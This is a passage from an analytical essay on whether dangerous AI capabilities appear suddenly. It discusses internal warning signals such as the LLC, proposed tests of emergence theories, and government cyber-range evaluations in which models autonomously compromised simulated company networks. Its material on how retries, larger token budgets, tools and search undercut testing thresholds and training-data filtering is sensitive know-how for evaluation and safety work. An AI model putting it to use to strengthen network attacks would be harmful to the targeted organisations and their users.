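Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC of a 3-million-parameter language model during training. They divided the run wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. In the first four, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and finally formed induction heads. Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. This is good evidence that the LLC detects real changes without researchers specifying them in advance, but the researchers found the boundaries by smoothing the finished curve and then matched them to changes they already knew about.

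Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. They make the same criticism of nearly all internal warning signs, because researchers study the finished mechanism, choose a measure that reflects it, and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

Smaller experiments have the same limitation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the LLC tracks the arrival of grokking even when calculated from training data alone. But its final value grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width learned the task, so no single value marks success. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the LLC of a toy model rose quickly during the model's transitions, so it can be used to detect them as they occur. *Less is More*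 (2025) instead measures the number of dimensions in which a model's internal representations vary locally. On modular addition, this number dropped in the runs that grokked.

Howe's work on grokking is a reason for caution about general measures. One probe that required no knowledge of the correct answers seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to training to shift the timing of grokking. Monitors based on weight size gave useful warning under the original settings but none after such changes. Progress measures based on a known mechanism, like those for modular addition, are more trustworthy, but they can't be used for a skill whose mechanism is unknown.

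### Could an experiment refute these theories?

Michaud writes in his January 2026 essay that no clean experiment could refute the quanta hypothesis. A skill that improves smoothly may depend on many small quanta, and a wrong scaling exponent may come from an extra assumption, such as how long a rare quantum takes to learn, rather than from the hypothesis itself.

Other accounts, such as Nayak and Varshney's, are similarly flexible. No single run can refute a theory that gives each run a 30% chance of success. It takes about 30 runs to distinguish a 30% chance from a 60% chance with less than a 5% risk of error in either direction.

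Specific versions of these theories can still be wrong, as the basic quanta model was when it overestimated the delay for rare parity puzzles. To forecast a jump, a version needs its numbers fixed beforehand. For the quanta model, those numbers are how often the skill is used in the planned training text and how many examples a network needs to learn it. If a network then learned the skill from a tenth of the predicted data, that version would be wrong, though the general idea might still be right.

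### What a fair test would require

The test would use a series of models that a developer plans to train with the same recipe. It would begin with tasks on which every existing model in the series scores at chance. Using only those models and the training text, forecasters would publish a range of compute within which each skill should appear, how steeply it should rise, and the probability that it won't appear at all. They would also have to fix the score that counts as success. Howe twice defined success as a share of a run's own highest score and had to abandon that definition because of outliers.

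Some of the tasks should be ones that the models cannot learn, so that a forecaster who predicts a jump on every task will sometimes be wrong. Developers could create such tasks by removing the text that a skill depends on, as Howe did with repetition. The forecasts should also have to beat a simple method, such as extrapolating from the loss.

A single correct prediction would prove little. If forecasters guessed at random which of four generations of models would first show each of ten unrelated skills, they would get at least five right about 8% of the time and at least six right about 2% of the time. Training several models per generation would help show whether a prediction failed because of a bad theory or bad luck, but few developers could afford it at large scale.

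Barez and colleagues describe a similar effort for memorisation, in which Biderman and others used smaller models and partly trained checkpoints to forecast whether a model would memorise particular passages. For complex skills, the fine-tuning method is the easiest to test this way, because it needs only models that still score at chance and predicts a range of losses that can be checked against later models.

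## What do the theories imply for hazardous capabilities at frontier scale?

Developers and governments can't wait for a test that careful before judging hazardous capabilities. Over a few months of OpenAI releases in 2026, models went from failing every attempt to break into a company network without human help to succeeding in every completed attempt. Some researchers had feared such jumps, while others had good reasons not to expect them.

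### The case for expecting jumps

Lavie and colleagues warn that if models acquire capabilities without any earlier signal, they "may move between different risk classes" too abruptly for anyone to prepare. Risk classes are used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Experiments give this worry some support. In the theory of copying, fully trained networks just short of the threshold show little sign of the skill. In the Manufactoria puzzles, a model that had failed 128 attempts at each test puzzle learned to solve nearly all of them. Those skills are simple, but harder problems aren't necessarily learned more gradually. For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues proved that the plateau can take up a growing share of training as the problem gets larger.

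Hazardous tasks can also be less forgiving than ordinary benchmarks, because partial success may be worth nothing to an intruder.

No one knows what to watch for inside the model either, because no one has worked out the mechanism a model uses to break into a computer network. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They expect the gap may widen as models grow, and that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

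### The case against

A network intrusion draws on many skills, such as programming, reading technical documents, noticing what matters in a long record and keeping to a plan for hours. If models learn these skills at different scales, their performance at intrusion should improve in many small steps that add up to a smooth curve, much as the loss does. Most of these skills are also useful outside hacking, so testers can track them on harmless tasks.

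The sharpest jumps on record come from small networks learning one artificial skill. No experiment has found a first-order transition in how a large language model learns a complex skill. Many of the plateaus disappeared when researchers changed the set-up, for example by adding problems of intermediate difficulty. Developers have commercial reasons to train on such problems, because they want steady progress.

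Tests of hacking ability showed fairly regular progress for more than a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a "time horizon" for hacking, which is the length of task, in human working time, that frontier models complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend holds, the horizon will grow fast but steadily, by about sixfold a year.

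The experiments show that individual skills can appear suddenly, while the argument from many skills is about capabilities that combine them.

### Which hazardous tasks could jump?

A capability is most likely to improve suddenly if it fails whenever any one of its components fails, the model can already perform all but one of those components reliably, and the model learns the last one suddenly. Few hazardous capabilities clearly meet all three conditions.

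Influence campaigns don't meet the first condition. Each convincing message does some harm by itself, so a model that writes slightly better messages is slightly more harmful. Searching for software flaws is similar when the attacker will accept any flaw in any of thousands of programs, because better models find more flaws, starting with the easier ones.

For biological weapons, the danger from a single user could jump while the danger from all users together rises gradually. A project fails if any essential part fails, but people do much of the work, and they differ in what they already know. A model that supplies one missing piece of knowledge could therefore be enough for someone who lacks only that piece, but not for someone who lacks five.

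An unaided attack on one particular network comes closest to meeting the conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on both individual tasks and longer scenarios.

| Type of individual task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
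| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The earlier model already did most of the network and vulnerability tasks reliably, so a modest further gain could have greatly increased the chance of completing an attack. But both models succeeded at about half of the isolated evasion tasks, which suggests that neither is reliable enough for an attack that requires staying hidden from a human security team. A jump in success on an undefended network would therefore be weak evidence of a similar jump on a defended one, and better evasion could cause a second jump later.

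### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most striking result so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into, and it represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately built weak route, and its security controls are stronger.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three OpenAI models.

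| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A fault in AISI's computers, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking, and nobody was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems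 or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in.

If all three models started with the same advantage, the setup error doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed. But it does affect where the threshold lies, because removing the first stage makes an attack easier when every stage has to succeed. A model that always succeeds from inside the network might often fail from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

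### How large was the jump?

A dozen runs can't show whether a change from no successes to all successes is a discontinuity or a steep rise. At the 95% confidence level, 11 successes in 11 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes came from 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%.

Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. An overall success rate of 22% then corresponds to about 93% reliability per step, and 76% corresponds to 98.6%. So the smallest change that fits the results is a fivefold reduction in errors per step. The real change was probably larger, but it need not have involved any new skill.

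The number of solved runs is a poor measure by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both had perfect scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 36% of the time and 39% of the money. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been behind GPT-6 Astra by the same proportions, it would have needed about 118 hours and $1,100 per run, and a test that stopped after 100 hours would have recorded it as a complete failure. This is only an illustration, but Thesis9 reports that AISI allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

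The models' official risk rating also changed. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical". A model is rated Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

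Models did move between risk classes within a few months, as Lavie and colleagues had feared. But a rating with a few levels can only change in steps, even if the ability it measures improves smoothly. OpenAI also gave some notice by announcing, before it released GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Did partial progress give a warning?

The best record of partial progress comes from an easier cyber range, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

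Models improved on this range for well over a year before any finished it. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By then, the best single run had reached 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version tested succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

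On The Last Ones, testers saw failed attempts get closer to success, and then some attempts, but not all, succeeded. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have seen no progress until April.

This progress showed that models would probably compromise harder networks, but not when. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The range had taken five months to build. The timing is hard to predict partly because steps on one range don't correspond to steps on another, especially when the second has no planned route. Even AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is.

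The trend was also changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold increase over a year. Its February estimate was 4.7 months, which implies a 5.9-fold increase, so three months of new results roughly doubled the forecast increase. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. At the time, AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about when a hacking capability would arrive, even if no model had gone through a hidden phase change.

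Early warnings are also limited because models with similar individual skills can differ in how well they combine those skills. The results for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, show this. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

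On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep planning and working for long enough. These causes would call for different forecasts, because a model might gain a missing skill suddenly, while its ability to keep working could improve with every general advance in agents.

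### Which theories fit?

Irregular found a sharp increase in overall performance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but smaller differences on individual tasks. The simplest explanation is that small gains in reliability on individual tasks compound into a large gain on complete attacks, so no single skill need have appeared suddenly.

Another possible explanation is that the Astra models gained a last missing skill. AISI reports that both models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. A network without a planted route may require this kind of research. But earlier ranges did have planted routes, so earlier models may have had less reason to try it. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by giving GPT-5.6 Sol small research problems that don't require a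 complete attack. If it could already solve them, the missing-skill explanation would look much weaker.

The other theories are harder to apply to this case. Testing the loss-threshold theory requires each model's pretraining loss, which outsiders don't have and which wouldn't reflect any differences in later training. A reinforcement-learning plateau would fit the abrupt change, but only OpenAI's training records could show whether one occurred.

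The 23 successful runs come from only two trained models, so they provide little evidence about how much chance in training affects the result. The two models may not even be independent, if OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, as the names suggest. A model trained again with a different seed might have turned out better or worse.

Zero Energy therefore shows that a capability can go from zero to near-certain success between two models, but the jump is no reason to believe that training produced the capability in one step. The result doesn't confirm any of the theories.

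### Removing the text

In the quanta model, the time it takes to learn a skill depends on how often the training data uses it. If this is right, removing text that uses the skill should delay or prevent learning it, which developers can test.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over that model.

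This is a problem for the simplest forecast, which would estimate a skill's use frequency by counting documents about hacking. It is less of a problem for the quanta model, in which use frequency includes every token that the skill helps to predict. Suppose a skill helps with ten tokens in ordinary computer code for every one in text about attacks. Removing all the text about attacks lowers the skill's use frequency by only 9%, so a network needs only 10% more data to learn it. Finding mistakes in programs is such a skill, because programmers do it every day for harmless reasons.

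The small drop in the score may also understate the effect. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If those were the failure rates for each step of a 20-step attack, the chance of completing it would fall from 14% to 1.5%. A test that averages over separate tasks would hide most of this difference.

Filtering had a stronger effect on knowledge of dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach them the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

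Unlike a skill, a fact usually can't be worked out from other text. If a fact appears only in documents that a developer removes, its use frequency falls to zero, and no amount of the remaining data will teach it. This suggests that knowledge-heavy hazards depend on how often the relevant text appears, while skill-heavy ones grow out of general ability. Filtering would delay the knowledge-heavy hazards more easily. To predict the skill-heavy ones, forecasters would do better to track general programming and planning ability than to count documents about attacks.

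Two cases aren't enough to establish this division, though. The models differed greatly in size, one test required practical work and the other mainly knowledge, and one filter may have been more thorough. The filtered models' resistance to retraining also doesn't fit a pure memoriser like Hutter's, which needs only one example of each fact. These models apparently lacked something that takes more text to rebuild, perhaps background knowledge that makes new facts easier to learn.

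A better experiment would train several otherwise identical models, removing a different share of the text that uses one skill from each model's training data. The quanta model predicts that removing half of that text will double the amount of data needed to learn the skill. The exponent of 0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured on parity puzzles implies about 1.75 times as many training steps. If the delay stayed near zero until almost all the relevant text was gone, the models would have to be learning the skill from ordinary text.

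### Common but hard to learn

Use frequency could also mislead because, as Michaud conjectures in his January 2026 essay, the mechanisms most relevant to safety may be common but hard to learn. In the quanta story, a network learns a skill late because the skill is rarely useful. These mechanisms would fall outside that story, since a network would learn them late even though they are useful very often.

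Long-range planning might help a model predict text wherever a person is working towards a goal, yet require many parts that are useless on their own. If so, a forecast based on how often the skill is useful would place it early in training, but it would appear much later. In the formula that Minniti and colleagues proposed, a skill's priority is its demand divided by its complexity, and long-range planning would be high in both.

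Experiments with small networks show that this can happen. The network did not solve some parity puzzles when every training example required them, because it could not find the right inputs to attend to. No one knows whether the same is true of any safety-relevant mechanism in a language model, and Michaud's suggestion remains a conjecture.

A mechanism that improves predictions on many tokens should change the overall loss when it forms, as induction heads do. A developer might then notice that something had changed, even without knowing what. But a rare skill would form without a noticeable change in the overall loss.

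### Tools, retries and thinking time

All of these theories concern what happens during training, but a finished model's results can change a great deal without any further learning.

One reason is the software around the model, which controls its inputs, memory and access to tools. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on this reasoning benchmark with the standard software and 99.9% with a different interface. A plot comparing an older model tested with the standard software to GPT-6 Astra tested with the other interface would show a jump partly created by the software.

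Thinking time has a similar effect. On The Last Ones, the number of steps a model completed grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its token budget. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Suppose a model completes 20 of an attack's 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 26 with 100 million. If the pattern continues, it will complete all 32 with a billion. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a billion would cost about $850 at the same price per token. A tester who spends $85 per run would report that the model can't complete the attack, but an attacker who spends $850 would succeed with the same model.

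Retries also raise the chance of success. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 30% of its runs on The Last Ones, so it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. That is higher than the newer version's 60% chance in a single attempt. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which would reduce the benefit of retrying.

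Retries make the rise in success steeper as well as earlier. In a long chain of independent steps, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% in a single attempt requires about a 22-fold reduction in errors per step. With five attempts, a fourfold reduction produces the same rise in the chance that at least one succeeds. Several independent routes through a computer network have the same effect as several attempts. Alternative routes make an attack less dependent on any one missing skill, but they don't guarantee a gradual rise.

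Tools can also supply missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Removing text from training gives less protection once a model can look things up. The models tested on Zero Energy had no internet access, so they could not search for missing information. According to Thesis9, AISI describes its results more generally as "a floor, not a ceiling", since solving a range doesn't show the most a model could achieve.

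Theories of learning still matter, because more attempts only help if each has some chance of success, and more thinking time can't supply a fact that a model neither knows nor can find. But a forecast has to specify the budget, the tools and the starting position, because it can be right about a model under some conditions and wrong about the same model under others.

### What each theory would need measured

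For a capability like the attack on Zero Energy, outside testers could make only some of the necessary measurements, because the others require training data and records that developers hold.

| Account | What to measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta | How many training tokens each component skill helps to predict, including uses in ordinary code, and how many examples models needed for similar skills | The developer |
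| Composition | Reliability at each step, whether failures fall in the same runs, and success at combining steps the model can already do | Outside testers |
| Percolation | Which skills the model can already combine, and whether it can link pairs it never saw together | Testers, with access to the training data |
| Loss threshold | Loss on a fixed set of text, and how fine-tuning moves the point where success begins | The developer |
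| Attention transitions | Whether the model attends to the right details in long records, and how this changes with the length of the record | Anyone with access to the model's internals |
| Chance across seeds | Success rates for several models trained with the same recipe | The developer, at great expense |
| Reinforcement-learning plateaus | The rate of rare successes before and during training, and the gaps in difficulty between training tasks | The developer |

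Composition would be the easiest to measure first, because testers already have the ranges. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol and several older models on the corrected version of Zero Energy, with the same tools, from both starting points and at several token budgets. For each run, they would record how far the model got and whether it failed because it lacked a skill or lost track of its plan. If the older models had been getting steadily closer to finishing, the jump from no successes to all successes would be mostly due to the pass mark. If they had all stopped at the same obstacle whatever the budget, and the Astra models got past it every time, a missing skill would be the better explanation.
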